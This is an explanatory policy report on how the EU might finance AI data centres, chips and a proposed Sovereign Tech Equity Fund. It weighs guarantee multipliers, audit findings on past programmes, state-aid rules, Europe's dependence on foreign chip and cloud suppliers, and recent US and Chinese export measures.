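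It is also far too small to pay for computing infrastructure. Its €5 billion would be 1% of the €500 billion von der Leyen called for. At Jensen Huang's prices, the largest planned investment of €300 million would buy about six megawatts of data centre capacity.

The EIB, the EU's public lender, has a larger scheme that puts money into private funds so they can make bigger investments. In November 2026, seven governments committed around €2 billion to a new round. Fourteen institutions, including Santander and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, declared an "intention" to channel more than €8 billion into growing European companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). The intention is not binding. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, reported later that month, would be up to ten times the size of the Scaleup Europe Fund.

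### How public support changes an investor's risk and return

Suppose a data centre costs €100 million. It has an 80% chance of attracting enough customers and paying back €115 million. Otherwise, it pays back only €50 million. On average it pays back €102 million, a return of 2%. An investor who could earn more from a government bond would turn it down. We can use these invented numbers to compare three kinds of support.

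With a guarantee, a public body covers the first €20 million of losses in return for a fee, say €1 million. If the project succeeds, the investor pays the fee and keeps €114 million. If it fails, the investor gets €50 million from the project and €20 million from the guarantee, which leaves €69 million after the fee. The average return rises to 5%. On average, the public body pays €4 million (20% of €20 million) and collects €1 million, so the guarantee costs it €3 million.

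In a co-investment on equal terms, the public body puts in €20 million and private investors put in €80 million. They share gains and losses in proportion, so each private euro has the same average return of 2% and can still lose half its value. Co-investment helps when a project is attractive but too big for the funds available, or when other investors trust the public partner's judgement, but not when investors consider the project too poor. A public investor can also agree to take losses first, which works much like a guarantee.

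With a purchase commitment, a public body promises to buy computing time once the site works. Suppose having one reliable customer raises the payback in the bad case to €80 million, while the discount the public buyer negotiates lowers the payback in the good case to €112 million. The average return is then 5.6%, and the investor can lose at most 20%. Banks may also lend more against a signed contract. But the investor still bears the risk of delays and construction problems. The gigafactory tender uses this method for its public share. The cost to taxpayers depends on whether public bodies need the computing time they promised to buy.

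| Support | Private money invested | Payback if it succeeds | Payback if it fails | Average return | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 million | €115 million | €50 million | 2% | 50% |
| Guarantee | €100 million | €114 million | €69 million | 5% | 31% |
| Equal co-investment | €80 million | €92 million | €40 million | 2% | 50% |
| Purchase commitment | €100 million | €112 million | €80 million | 5.6% | 20% |

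### What €10 billion of protection could achieve

A public guarantee can also cover many projects at once. Suppose the EU offers first-loss protection for projects that cost €100 billion in total, agreeing to pay the first €10 billion of any losses. If the projects together lose €6 billion, the EU pays all of it and the investors lose nothing. If they lose €25 billion, the EU pays €10 billion and the investors lose the other €15 billion.

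The multiplier is the mobilised investment divided by the public contribution, so here it is 10. That calculation assumes that nobody would have built any of the projects without the guarantee. The extent to which public support leads to investment that would not otherwise have happened is called additionality.

If investors would have built half of the projects anyway, the guarantee adds only €50 billion. The table is based on assumed losses of €8 billion in total, all of which the EU would cover.

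| | All projects are additional | Half would have been built anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Projects supported | €100 billion | €100 billion |
| Multiplier as usually reported | 10 | 10 |
| New investment | €100 billion | €50 billion |
| New investment per euro of protection | €10 | €5 |
| Public cost per euro of new investment | 8 cents | 16 cents |

The reported multiplier is the same in both columns. It can also rise without any extra building if the EU divides the investment by the budget money it sets aside instead of by the full amount of protection. For InvestEU, the current guarantee programme, the EU set aside 40% of the guarantee's value to cover expected losses. At that rate, €10 billion of protection would require only €4 billion from the budget, and the multiplier would be 25.

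If each euro of guarantees supported ten euros of investment, the EU would need €50 billion of guarantees to support €500 billion of AI projects. If half the projects would have happened anyway and the EU wanted €500 billion of new investment, it would need €100 billion. The June draft of the next long-term budget limits guarantees to €70 billion across all sectors. Von der Leyen gave only a total, so €50 billion of guarantees might meet the stated need even if Europe gained only half as much new capacity as the figure suggests.

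Companies have an incentive to seek the guarantee for projects they would have built anyway, because it makes those projects safer or cheaper to finance. The EU could reduce this problem by accepting only projects that private investors have rejected, but those would probably have higher losses, and €10 billion could run out quickly. Falling chip prices could hurt many AI data centres at once, so a portfolio of them is less diversified than one that also includes wind farms and hospitals.

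### The record of the 2015 investment fund

The European Fund for Strategic Investments, or the Juncker plan, was the EU's largest test of this approach. The EU provided a €26 billion guarantee and the EIB added €7.5 billion. The EIB Group (the bank and its subsidiary for smaller companies) was supposed to turn this into about €100 billion of loans and investments. Other investors would bring the total to €500 billion, for a target multiplier of 15. By the end of 2022, the EIB Group reported a total of €503 billion and a multiplier of 16.

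The European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025) examined data on all 1,531 operations and checked the calculations for 20 of them in detail, choosing those with the highest and lowest multipliers. The auditors estimated that the €503 billion was overstated by €131 billion:

- €77 billion represented investment expected from money that banks and funds had not yet passed on to companies.
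- €46 billion came from crediting the fund with the results of other EU programmes.
- About €7 billion came from cancelled loans and out-of-date figures.

The corrected total is about €372 billion, which implies a multiplier of 11 or 12. The auditors still concluded that the fund had contributed substantially to closing the investment gap left by the 2008 financial crisis.

Any new equity fund risks repeating the largest error. Private funds had not yet invested €7.8 billion, nearly all of it meant for buying shares, but the EIB Group had already counted about ten times that amount as mobilised. Equity funds often take years to find suitable companies. Of the €15.7 billion that companies received through the fund's equity programme for smaller firms, 16% went outside the EU, including about €1.2 billion to companies in the United States. The rules allowed this, and the EIB Group left these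 investments out of the mobilised total. A fund meant to strengthen technological sovereignty would need stricter rules on investment outside the EU.

Even the corrected €372 billion includes the full cost of projects that might have gone ahead without support. In the auditors' example, a €15,000 project would have gone ahead as a €10,000 project without the guarantee. The guarantee adds €5,000 of investment, but the official method counts all €15,000. The EIB's methodology states that the fund's causal effect "cannot be conclusively proven". Two evaluations in 2018 recommended a more rigorous study, but the Commission had not carried one out by the end of 2024 because, it said, it lacked the data.

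Without such a study, most of the evidence comes from asking participants. In the 2025 audit, 11 of 12 equity funds said the EIB Group's involvement had attracted other investors. Ten of 19 banks and other lenders said they could finance projects they would otherwise have had to refuse. The respondents had all benefited from the programme, and the auditors did not choose them as a representative sample.

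An earlier audit by the European Court of Auditors, in 2019, got less favourable answers when it surveyed companies and financial institutions that had dealt directly with the EIB on infrastructure and innovation projects. Of 86 respondents, 27 (31%) said they could have financed their project entirely from other sources. Nearly all of these had chosen the EIB because it was cheaper. The other 59 said they could not have carried out the project without the fund, or would have done it later or on a smaller scale. One recipient, a gas network company, had raised €0.9 billion on the bond market in recent years, some of it shortly before signing its EIB loan.

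If 31% of the corrected total would have been invested anyway, the new investment would be about €257 billion, roughly half the reported figure, with a multiplier of about 8. This is only an illustration, because the survey counted respondents rather than euros and covered only part of the fund. The true figure could be lower, since some of the 59 would have built a smaller project without help.

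The 2019 audit also found some implausible individual multipliers. In one case the EIB cut its loan from 29% of a project's cost to 9%, and other investors made up the difference. The EIB then reported a multiplier of about 53, because it attributed the whole project to a small loan. It also reported a multiplier of 30 for a €125 million investment in a group of funds, while the auditors calculated about 8. The head of the EIB disputed the auditors' methods, and the Commission said they lacked "the full picture", according to Science|Business' *Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan*.

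By the end of 2023, the EU had paid out €309 million on the fund's guarantee, a little over 1% of its value. This low figure may mean the EIB chose projects well, or that many of them were not very risky and needed less help. Some operations run until 2080, so the final cost is unknown.

### InvestEU and the Innovation Fund

InvestEU succeeded the Juncker plan for 2021 to 2027, with an initial guarantee of €26.2 billion. The European Commission's *InvestEU interim evaluation* (2024) concluded that the guarantee had high additionality because it allowed lenders to finance riskier projects. The evaluation also relied on economic simulations that compared InvestEU with no programme. Such simulations can estimate effects on growth and jobs, but the results depend on assumptions about how much of the investment is new.

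Counter Balance, a group that campaigns on public banks, is much more critical in its *New report*. It notes that the Commission credits InvestEU with nearly €300 billion of investment over four years, but argues that this figure is an estimate and that only a fraction of the investment has taken place. It also says that some guarantees went to companies with ample money of their own. The group opposes this kind of support in general, but its criticism of the figures closely matches the auditors' findings on the earlier fund.

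The auditors recommended in 2025 that the Commission count investment only after the money reaches companies, and that it develop a way to measure additionality afterwards. Both recommendations also apply to future programmes, so governments and the Parliament could start by writing them into the regulation for the European Competitiveness Fund.

Grants also face delays. The EU's Innovation Fund for clean technology has awarded €12.3 billion since 2021 but paid out only 2.7% of it, according to Science|Business' *Auditors question design of €40 billion clean tech fund*. About one in five of its projects failed.

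### Do investors need capital, or customers and cheap power?

Some critics argue that Europe has plenty of money, but that investors hold back because European AI companies have too few customers and electricity costs too much. If so, guarantees would address investors' reluctance but not its causes. Iceye's €1 billion funding round fits this view, since a company with strong demand for its product raised money easily.

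At the prices used earlier, a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about €49 billion to build and €0.9 billion a year to power. Halving the price of power would save about €440 million a year, while cutting the cost of financing by one percentage point would save about €490 million. Cheap capital and cheap electricity therefore matter about equally at this scale.

Finding customers matters far more than cheaper power. If the chips last five years and the rest of the site lasts 20, wear and electricity together cost about €8 billion a year. Suppose the owner sets prices that would cover this cost if every chip were in use. If customers rent only half the capacity, the owner loses about €4 billion a year in revenue, nine times what cheaper power would save. Investors will therefore first check whether a site has signed contracts with customers.

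A lack of power at the site can still stop a project. A developer who buys chips and then waits two years for a grid connection loses much of the chips' useful life. A guarantee can't shorten that wait, though it might compensate the investor for it.

Europe has demand for AI computing, but much of it goes to American cloud companies. Public purchase commitments, which Macron proposed after the Dublin meeting, could give European suppliers their first customers. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act also aims to increase demand for sovereign cloud services, according to an expert quoted by Soares and Jahangir. Taxpayers bear the extra cost when public bodies pay more for a European service.

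Raising capital remains a separate problem for companies that develop AI models. They must pay for chips and researchers long before they know whether customers will want the result, so a contract for computing time does not help them much. They need shareholders who can afford to lose the money. For data centres, a purchase commitment is probably the better use of public funds, because it addresses the risk of empty capacity and provides computing time in return.

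## What has been proposed to finance technological sovereignty?

Twelve days after the Dublin meeting, the Commission announced a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in European AI, quantum and other technology companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, wants it to have €50 billion of public and private money, a tenth of the €500 billion. The Commission has proposed a law that prepares for the fund but does not plan to present the details until February 2027. The EU's own contribution could be as little as €7 billion and depends on a long-term budget that leaders have not agreed on.

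### The targets from June

Some of the thinking behind the fund predates Dublin. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* lists the sums in the package that the Commission published on 3 June 2026:

- €200 billion for data centres, to be reached by 2036;
- €120 billion more for the chip industry;
- €100 billion for gigafactories, AI and cloud services;
- €2 billion for open-source software, spread over seven years.

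Most of these are targets for mobilised investment. The Commission accepted that public budgets could not pay for it all and wanted to use public money as a "co-investment anchor" for private capital, mainly through the European Competitiveness Fund.

The four sums total €422 billion, close enough to €500 billion to suggest that von der Leyen's estimate has a similar origin, though the categories may overlap (a gigafactory is also a data centre) and no account links the two totals. A remark by Virkkunen also suggests that the €500 billion covers more than AI. She said in mid-November that a €50 billion fund would be a tenth of what Europe needs for full technological sovereignty, according to InternetUA's *ЄС планує створити фонд на €50 млрд для інвестицій у ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on the Financial Times' reporting. So Xinhua's broader reading of the Dublin figure is probably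 right, and chips and cloud services would take a large part of the money.

The €500 billion may run to 2036, like the June target for data centres, in which case Europe would invest about €50 billion a year. At the prices used earlier, the €200 billion for data centres would buy about four gigawatts, while the whole €500 billion could buy ten.

### From Dublin to Strasbourg

The Financial Times reported the plan for the fund on 25 November, citing two officials. The Commission confirmed it within hours, according to *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* (Stanciuc, 2026). Virkkunen presented it that day in Strasbourg with the Quantum Act, a proposed law to help turn Europe's quantum research into products. "No company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance," she told reporters.

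The fund appears to be at least part of the "ambitious proposal" that von der Leyen promised in Dublin, since InternetUA links the two. The article reports that the Commission will give the details at the leaders' meeting at Alden Biesen in February, probably the "next meeting" she meant.

The budget summit in Brussels began the day after the announcement, but its published agenda did not include the fund. The technology meeting in Paris on 2 December, held to launch a research initiative, had no power to approve the fund.

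### What is official and what is only reported

The European Commission has formally proposed a law, but it is mainly about quantum technology. The Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* says the law "lays the groundwork" for the fund but gives no amount for it. *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal leaves research funding to the next EU budget.

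The proposal's wording could affect whether the fund can invest in AI companies. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo that draws on Politico's reporting, quotes the proposal as referring to "equity financing for strategic quantum companies and projects under STEF", the fund's initials. Virkkunen described a broader purpose, saying the fund would finance all the critical technologies Europe needs for its technological sovereignty and economic security, according to a report from the French news agency AFP published by Blick as *L'UE veut un fonds souverain de 50 milliards pour l'IA* (2026). If the Quantum Act authorises investment only in quantum companies, the Commission will need another legal basis for AI, perhaps the regulation for the European Competitiveness Fund.

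Virkkunen named the €50 billion figure in public, but no law or budget contains it. Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the Commission had not fixed an official amount. It is also unclear whether the figure is a maximum or closer to a minimum, since the Financial Times wrote of "up to" €50 billion while Virkkunen called it a "starting point".

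| Feature | What is known | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | €50 billion, public and private money together | Virkkunen's stated target |
| Public money | EU budget and member states | Reported by Politico |
| Private money | Up to €6 for each euro from the EU | Reported by the Financial Times; still under discussion |
| Legal basis | The proposed Quantum Act, at least for quantum companies | Official proposal, not yet law |
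| Manager | An independent firm, as with the Scaleup Europe Fund | Reported by the Financial Times |
| Eligible companies | European companies in all critical technologies, including AI | Stated by Virkkunen |
| Ownership conditions | Press accounts mention none for the fund | Open |
| Start date | Press accounts give none | Open |

The reports differ on the role of the European Investment Bank (EIB). Politico names it among the partners that would supply public money. According to the Financial Times, Virkkunen has discussed the fund with the bank, which could offer financial expertise without taking on investment risk.

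The Quantum Act would bar companies under non-EU control from public quantum contracts. The Commission could write a similar rule for the fund, but it would have to decide how much foreign ownership is acceptable. A strict limit would exclude some of the companies that most need money, because many European start-ups have already turned to American investors.

### Who has to agree, and when the fund could start

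The fund needs several separate agreements. The Council and the Parliament must pass the Quantum Act, probably by qualified majority in the Council, and all 27 governments must agree on the long-term budget that would supply the EU's contribution. Governments that want to contribute must find the money in their own budgets, and private investors must then decide to join.

*Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) illustrates the problem with a €50 billion cheque, dated 2028, with 27 empty signature boxes. The date is about right because money from the next budget cannot be spent before January 2028. If leaders agree the budget late, or the Council and Parliament take a long time to pass the laws, the first investments could come in 2029.

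The Scaleup Europe Fund took much less time to set up. Von der Leyen announced it in September 2025, and it was ready to invest 11 months later. This was possible because the Commission could create it inside the existing European Innovation Council Fund and pay its share from Horizon Europe, which already had a budget. The Commission could try the same approach for a small first stage of the new fund, though it would have to take the money from other programmes.

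### How much would the EU pay, and how far would it go?

The fund would hold €50 billion, so reaching €500 billion would take nine more euros of investment for each euro in the fund. Most of the fund itself would come from investors other than the EU. If private investors put in six euros for each EU euro, and nobody else contributed, the EU would pay a seventh of the fund, about €7.1 billion. Reaching €500 billion would then take 69 euros from other investors for each EU euro.

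The table also shows two less optimistic cases. One is the Scaleup Europe Fund, to which the EU has committed €1 billion of a targeted €5 billion, so other investors would have to contribute €4 for every €1 from the EU. The other, in the last row, assumes that the EU has to match other investors euro for euro.

| Other euros in the fund for each EU euro | EU money | Other money in the fund | Other euros each EU euro must attract to reach €500 billion |
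|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | €7.1 billion | €42.9 billion | 69 |
| 4 | €10 billion | €40 billion | 49 |
| 1 | €25 billion | €25 billion | 19 |

The EU could afford the first two. Under António Costa's budget plan, the digital part of the Competitiveness Fund would probably get about €46 billion, and €7.1 billion is 15% of that. An EU contribution of €25 billion would take more than half and compete directly with the gigafactories and chip projects for money.

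Virkkunen presented the €50 billion fund as a tenth of what Europe needs, so she does not expect it to raise the whole €500 billion. It could still bring in much more than €50 billion. If it provided a third of the money each time a company sold new shares, companies would raise €150 billion in total. If they also borrowed one euro for every euro of new shares, the total would be €300 billion. Borrowing that much is plausible for data centres but much less so for AI developers.

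The Commission wants the fund to take large stakes, but this conflicts with its aim of using a little public money to attract a lot of private money. To turn €50 billion into €500 billion through share sales alone, the fund could provide only a tenth of the money raised in each. It would then usually be a minor shareholder with little influence over where a company is based or who buys it.

### How buying shares differs from grants and loans

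Shares differ most from grants and loans when many of the companies are likely to fail. Suppose a public body puts €100 million into each of ten young companies, and any loans carry simple interest of 5% a year. After five years, six companies have failed and can repay nothing, three are worth what they were at the start, and one is worth ten times as much.

| Instrument | Six failures | Three that kept their value | One success | Total back from €1 billion |
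|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Loans | €0 | €375 million | €125 million | €500 million |
| Shares | €0 | €300 million | €1 billion | €1.3 billion |

A lender would have to charge about 30% a year to break even on these ten companies, and few start-ups could pay that. Shares suit them better because the company owes nothing until it succeeds. But the result depends almost entirely on one company, and if it had failed too, the shares would have returned €300 million, less than the loans.

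The public body also gets its money back only when it sells its shares, often after about ten years. The highest bidder may be American, so a fund meant to keep companies European could end up turning down the best price.

Shares can also carry voting rights, unlike grants and ordinary loans. In many European countries, an owner of more than a quarter of the votes can block a merger or a change to the company's statutes. Other shareholders can still sell their shares to a foreign buyer, unless they have signed an agreement that restricts sales. Such a stake is also expensive. A quarter of a company worth €10 billion, roughly the value of the satellite operator Iceye, costs €2.5 billion, so the whole fund could buy only 20 stakes of that size.

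### Who would bear the losses?

None of the press accounts explains how the investors in the fund would share losses, although this could decide whether private investors take part. Suppose the EU contributes a seventh of the €50 billion fund, or about €7.1 billion, and the fund loses 30%, or €15 billion. If investors shared losses in proportion to their contributions, the EU would lose €2.1 billion and the others €12.9 billion. If the EU took losses first, it would lose its entire €7.1 billion, and the others would lose €7.9 billion, or 18% of their money instead of 30%.

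Equal terms would be simpler and safer for taxpayers, and the Scaleup Europe Fund uses them. But the new fund is supposed to make larger, riskier and longer-term investments than existing schemes. Pension funds and insurers may refuse to invest six euros for every euro from the EU unless they get some protection. The Commission may then have to accept a smaller fund or give taxpayers worse terms.

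### What state-aid rules require

EU law generally bans governments from favouring particular companies with public money in ways that distort competition, unless the Commission approves the aid or an exemption applies. A government can break this rule by buying shares at a price or on terms that a private investor would refuse.

The basic test is whether a private investor in a similar position would have made the same investment. A government can pass it most easily by investing at the same time and on the same terms as private investors who put in a significant share of the money. If the government takes the first losses, it may be giving aid to the other investors as well as to the company.

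The state-aid ban covers money that national authorities control, so it does not normally apply to money that the Commission awards directly from the EU budget. The EU's financial rules still require the Commission to design its investment schemes so that they do not distort competition.

National contributions to the fund are therefore more of a problem than the EU's own €7 billion or so. A government that pays in €1 billion will probably want some of it to go to companies at home. The more say it has in choosing the companies, the more likely the investment is to count as state aid. An exemption lets governments invest on softer terms in small and young companies without asking the Commission first, but its 2023 version covered at most €16.5 million per company. The fund's investments would be many times larger.

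An independent manager would help with this. The Austrian research portal era.gv.at (2026) reports that the Commission chose EQT to manage the Scaleup Europe Fund through an open competition. The new fund could choose its manager the same way, which would also make it harder for ministers to lobby for national favourites.

### The case for the fund

The Commission's main argument is that the EU has nothing to offer companies that need very large investments. A Commission official told reporters that the European Innovation Council can invest up to €30 million in a company and the Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, and that quantum companies often have to look outside Europe for more. AI developers can need far more than €300 million. In 2025, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, more than four times the Scaleup Europe Fund's limit.

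Supporters also expect the fund to give other investors confidence. A pension fund without its own AI experts may be more willing to invest in a company if a large, specialised investor has already examined it and put in its own money. This would work only if other investors believed the fund's manager chose companies on their merits.

The aim is to keep companies in Europe, according to *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026). The EIB's record is some evidence that public investors can back successful companies. Its Tech Champions programme, which invests through private funds, now has stakes in 15 unlisted companies each worth more than $1 billion, Stanciuc reports. But this does not show that the companies would have left Europe or run short of money without the programme.

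Macron supports the €50 billion figure. Governments can defend buying shares to voters more easily than paying subsidies, because taxpayers get part of the profit if a company does well.

### Criticisms

Gupta argues that the EU delivers when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and falls short when it relies on private money it cannot control. The record of earlier pledges mostly supports this. The EU and member states bought supercomputers for the AI factories, which are in use. The Chips Act depended on companies such as Intel, which cancelled its German plants. The 2015 investment fund is a partial counterexample, since it supported about €372 billion of investment even after the auditors' corrections. However, most of the projects it backed were safer than AI start-ups.

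Gerke warns in *Sovereign Technology Equity Fund* that the dispute over the EU budget could cause the plan to fail. The dispute is a serious risk to the timetable, but a smaller one to the fund's existence. Seven billion euros is about 0.4% of Costa's proposed budget, so the Commission could probably find the money in almost any budget leaders might agree on. A long delay would do more harm, because the companies that need money in 2027 may have found American investors by 2028.

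It is less clear why the EU needs another fund. The European Innovation Council made much the same case for the Scaleup Europe Fund, writing that no fund of comparable size made direct equity investments in Europe's strategic technology companies at the growth stage. The Commission hopes to expand that fund from €5 billion to €25 billion, according to Stanciuc. Its largest planned investment is €300 million, or 6% of €5 billion. At the same proportion, a €25 billion fund could invest €1.5 billion in one company, enough to have matched ASML's investment in Mistral. Expanding the fund would also avoid the cost of setting up a second manager and a second set of rules. But its manager, EQT, looks for commercial returns over a normal fund's life, and strategic companies may need owners who can wait longer for returns.

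A fund manager who invests purely on commercial grounds will tend to choose companies that private investors already want, as with Iceye. If the Commission tells the manager to choose companies for their strategic importance, returns will probably be lower and private investors will be harder to find. An independent manager protects the fund from political favouritism, but someone still has to decide how much profit to give up for sovereignty.

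A fund this large could also push up share prices. Europe has few AI companies that can absorb hundreds of millions of euros, and if the fund competes for their shares, private investors may have to pay more or drop out. According to the HedgeCo article, which raises both risks, investors are likely to watch closely how the fund makes its decisions.

Many smaller companies would gain little from the fund. GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026) notes that quantum companies would have to share it with other industries, and suggests that a quantum start-up might benefit sooner from access to a test facility and a first public customer. Many AI start-ups also need customers and computing time long before they need a €300 million investment.

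## Would the spending make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers?

New data centres could make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but it would have to buy far more American-designed chips. If the whole €500 billion went into data centres, around €320 billion would pay for those chips and related equipment. Europe could make progress in cloud services and AI models within a few years, but in raw materials and advanced chip manufacturing it would probably take ten years or more. Connecting a new data centre to the grid takes almost ten years in some cities.

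### What Europe supplies and what it imports

The table covers the supply chain of an AI service, from mined metals to the finished model. The last column gives rough estimates for fully funded projects.

| Layer | European share | Main foreign suppliers | How soon money could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Almost none of the world's gallium and rare earths | China | 3 to 5 years for a refinery, often more than 10 for a mine |
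| Chip-making equipment | About a quarter of world sales | United States, Japan | Europe is already strong |
| Chip design | Less than 1% of world revenue | United States | 3 to 5 years for a first chip, longer for its software |
| Chip manufacture | About 10% of the world chip market, but no leading AI chips | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | About 10 years for the most advanced chips |
| Data centres | About 5% of the world's AI compute | United States | 2 to 3 years where power is available |
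| Electricity | Nearly all of what the EU uses | United States and Norway for gas, China for solar panels | 5 to 10 years for major power lines |
| Cloud services | About 15% of the European market | United States | 3 to 5 years, if customers switch |
| Models | 3 notable models in 2024, against 40 American and 15 Chinese | United States, China | 1 to 3 years for a capable model |

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in hard drives and cooling fans. It also produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some power and radio chips. Chinese producers can undercut a European refinery, so it needs customers who will pay extra for a second source. Under a 2024 law, the EU aims to get no more than 65% of any strategic raw material from a single non-EU country by 2030. Silicon is less of a problem, since Germany's Siltronic is one of five companies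 that make most of the world's silicon wafers.

Europe is weakest in chip design. A start-up can design a processor in a few years, but Nvidia's customers have been writing software for its programming platform, CUDA, for almost two decades and would have to adapt that software to a new processor. Chip designers also need specialised software, mostly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. The US government restricted sales of this design software to China for several weeks in 2025.

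TSMC manufactures Nvidia's leading chips, mainly in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that is used with them. TSMC's plant in Dresden will use much older processes, suited to cars and industrial machines. The EU's most advanced chip plant, at Leixlip near Dublin, belongs to Intel. Japan's experience gives an idea of what catching up costs. The Japanese government has promised more than €10 billion to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that hopes to begin mass production of advanced chips in 2027.

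The cloud figure comes from Synergy Research, a market research firm, which in 2025 put Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the European cloud market at about 70%. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) cites a study for the Parliament's industry committee that found that American companies dominate almost all major layers of software. A customer who wants to leave an American cloud provider may therefore have to replace programs as well as move data. The model counts are from Stanford University's AI Index and are two years old, but American and Chinese companies still develop the strongest models.

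A foreign government could cut off some of these supplies much faster than others. An American company can close access to a model or a cloud account within hours. Chips already installed in Europe would keep working if exports stopped, although their owners might lose repairs and software updates and could not replace them when they wore out. Replacing an American cloud service with a European-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips would therefore give Europe several years to respond to a cut-off, even though the chips are also American.

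### ASML, the company others depend on

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The newest cost around €350 million each. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need these machines for their most advanced products, so Nvidia depends on ASML too. ASML relies on two German suppliers, Zeiss for mirrors and Trumpf for lasers.

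Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's machines if another government cut off its access to AI, but carrying out the threat would be hard. ASML makes important parts of its light sources in San Diego, which gives the United States some control over exports. A ban on sales to TSMC would also reduce the supply of the chips Europe wants to buy. And the ban would take time to work, because TSMC could keep using the machines it has, at least until they needed parts or servicing that only ASML can provide.

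National governments issue export licences, so the decision would not belong to the EU either. The Netherlands has so far used this power mostly to support American policy. For example, it has never allowed ASML to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, a policy it adopted under American pressure.

### How much of the €500 billion would leave Europe?

Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion, or 58% to 70%, goes to Nvidia. Builders could choose chips from AMD or Google, which may be cheaper, but those are also American designs.

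| How the €500 billion is spent | Cost of American-designed chips and related equipment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All on data centres, over 4 years | €318 billion | 64% |
| Half on data centres, over 4 years | €159 billion | 32% |
| All on data centres, over 10 years, replacing chips after 5 | €376 billion | 75% |

The share is highest for the ten-year programme because it has to replace its first chips. European companies such as Siemens and Schneider Electric mainly supply power and cooling equipment, which needs replacing less often.

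The table probably understates the imports, because Asian companies make much of the memory, storage and other hardware in the rest of the budget. If the other half of the second row went to chip plants, some of that money would also leave Europe, because the plants need American and Japanese machines as well as ASML's.

A very small share of the money would also return to Europe. Nvidia pays roughly a quarter of its revenue to suppliers, so they would receive about €80 billion of the €318 billion. If TSMC received half of that, spent a third of its share on new plants and equipment, and used a quarter of that spending for lithography, the Dutch company ASML would earn about €3 billion, or 1% of what Europe had paid.

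Paying foreign suppliers does not by itself make Europe less secure. Imported chips that run for five years in a European data centre may give Europe more control than a service rented from abroad by the month. But high imports weaken the argument that the programme would build up European industry, and if a government borrowed to pay for it, much of the immediate benefit would go to companies abroad.

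### The American order of June 2026

The risk of a cut-off became much less theoretical on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models remained available.

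The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. It called the order a misunderstanding, because the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic began to restore access the next day. Four days before the restrictions ended, Anthropic announced that the government had already authorised access for a small group of American cybersecurity firms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful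 AI models, Anthropic says*.

The European Commission warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen said the AI access cut "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) described a further delay in access for the EU itself.

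The order is good evidence that Washington can cut off European users without notice, but not that it intends to do so again. It lasted 18 days, and American customers lost access too. The restrictions had already ended when NewsIreland.EU wrote on 30 November that President Trump was limiting foreign access to advanced models. Von der Leyen's warning in the same article, that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", does not depend on whether a restriction is in force. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, links the shutdown to Europe's growing desire for AI sovereignty.

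American controls can also apply to chips outside the United States. On 16 November the US government issued a rule on remote access that requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The previous week, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

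The rule targets China and singles out countries in Asia and South America for extra licensing, so it would change little for most European data centres. But a European operator with Chinese customers would have to follow it, so owning the building and the chips does not give Europe full control over who can use them.

### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October, China published draft controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft would ban companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents designed for uses such as defence. The government could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed that size, although the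 draft does not name them.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposed AI export controls would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and that technology already released as open source would remain free to use. European companies could therefore keep the Chinese models they have already downloaded. The developer of a later, larger model might need a Chinese export licence before those companies could run it on their own computers, though the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source technology.

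The draft would therefore be strictest about companies running Chinese models on their own machines, the form of use that gives Europeans the most control. These companies can keep using the models if relations with China get worse, whereas a company that connects to a server in China can lose access at once.

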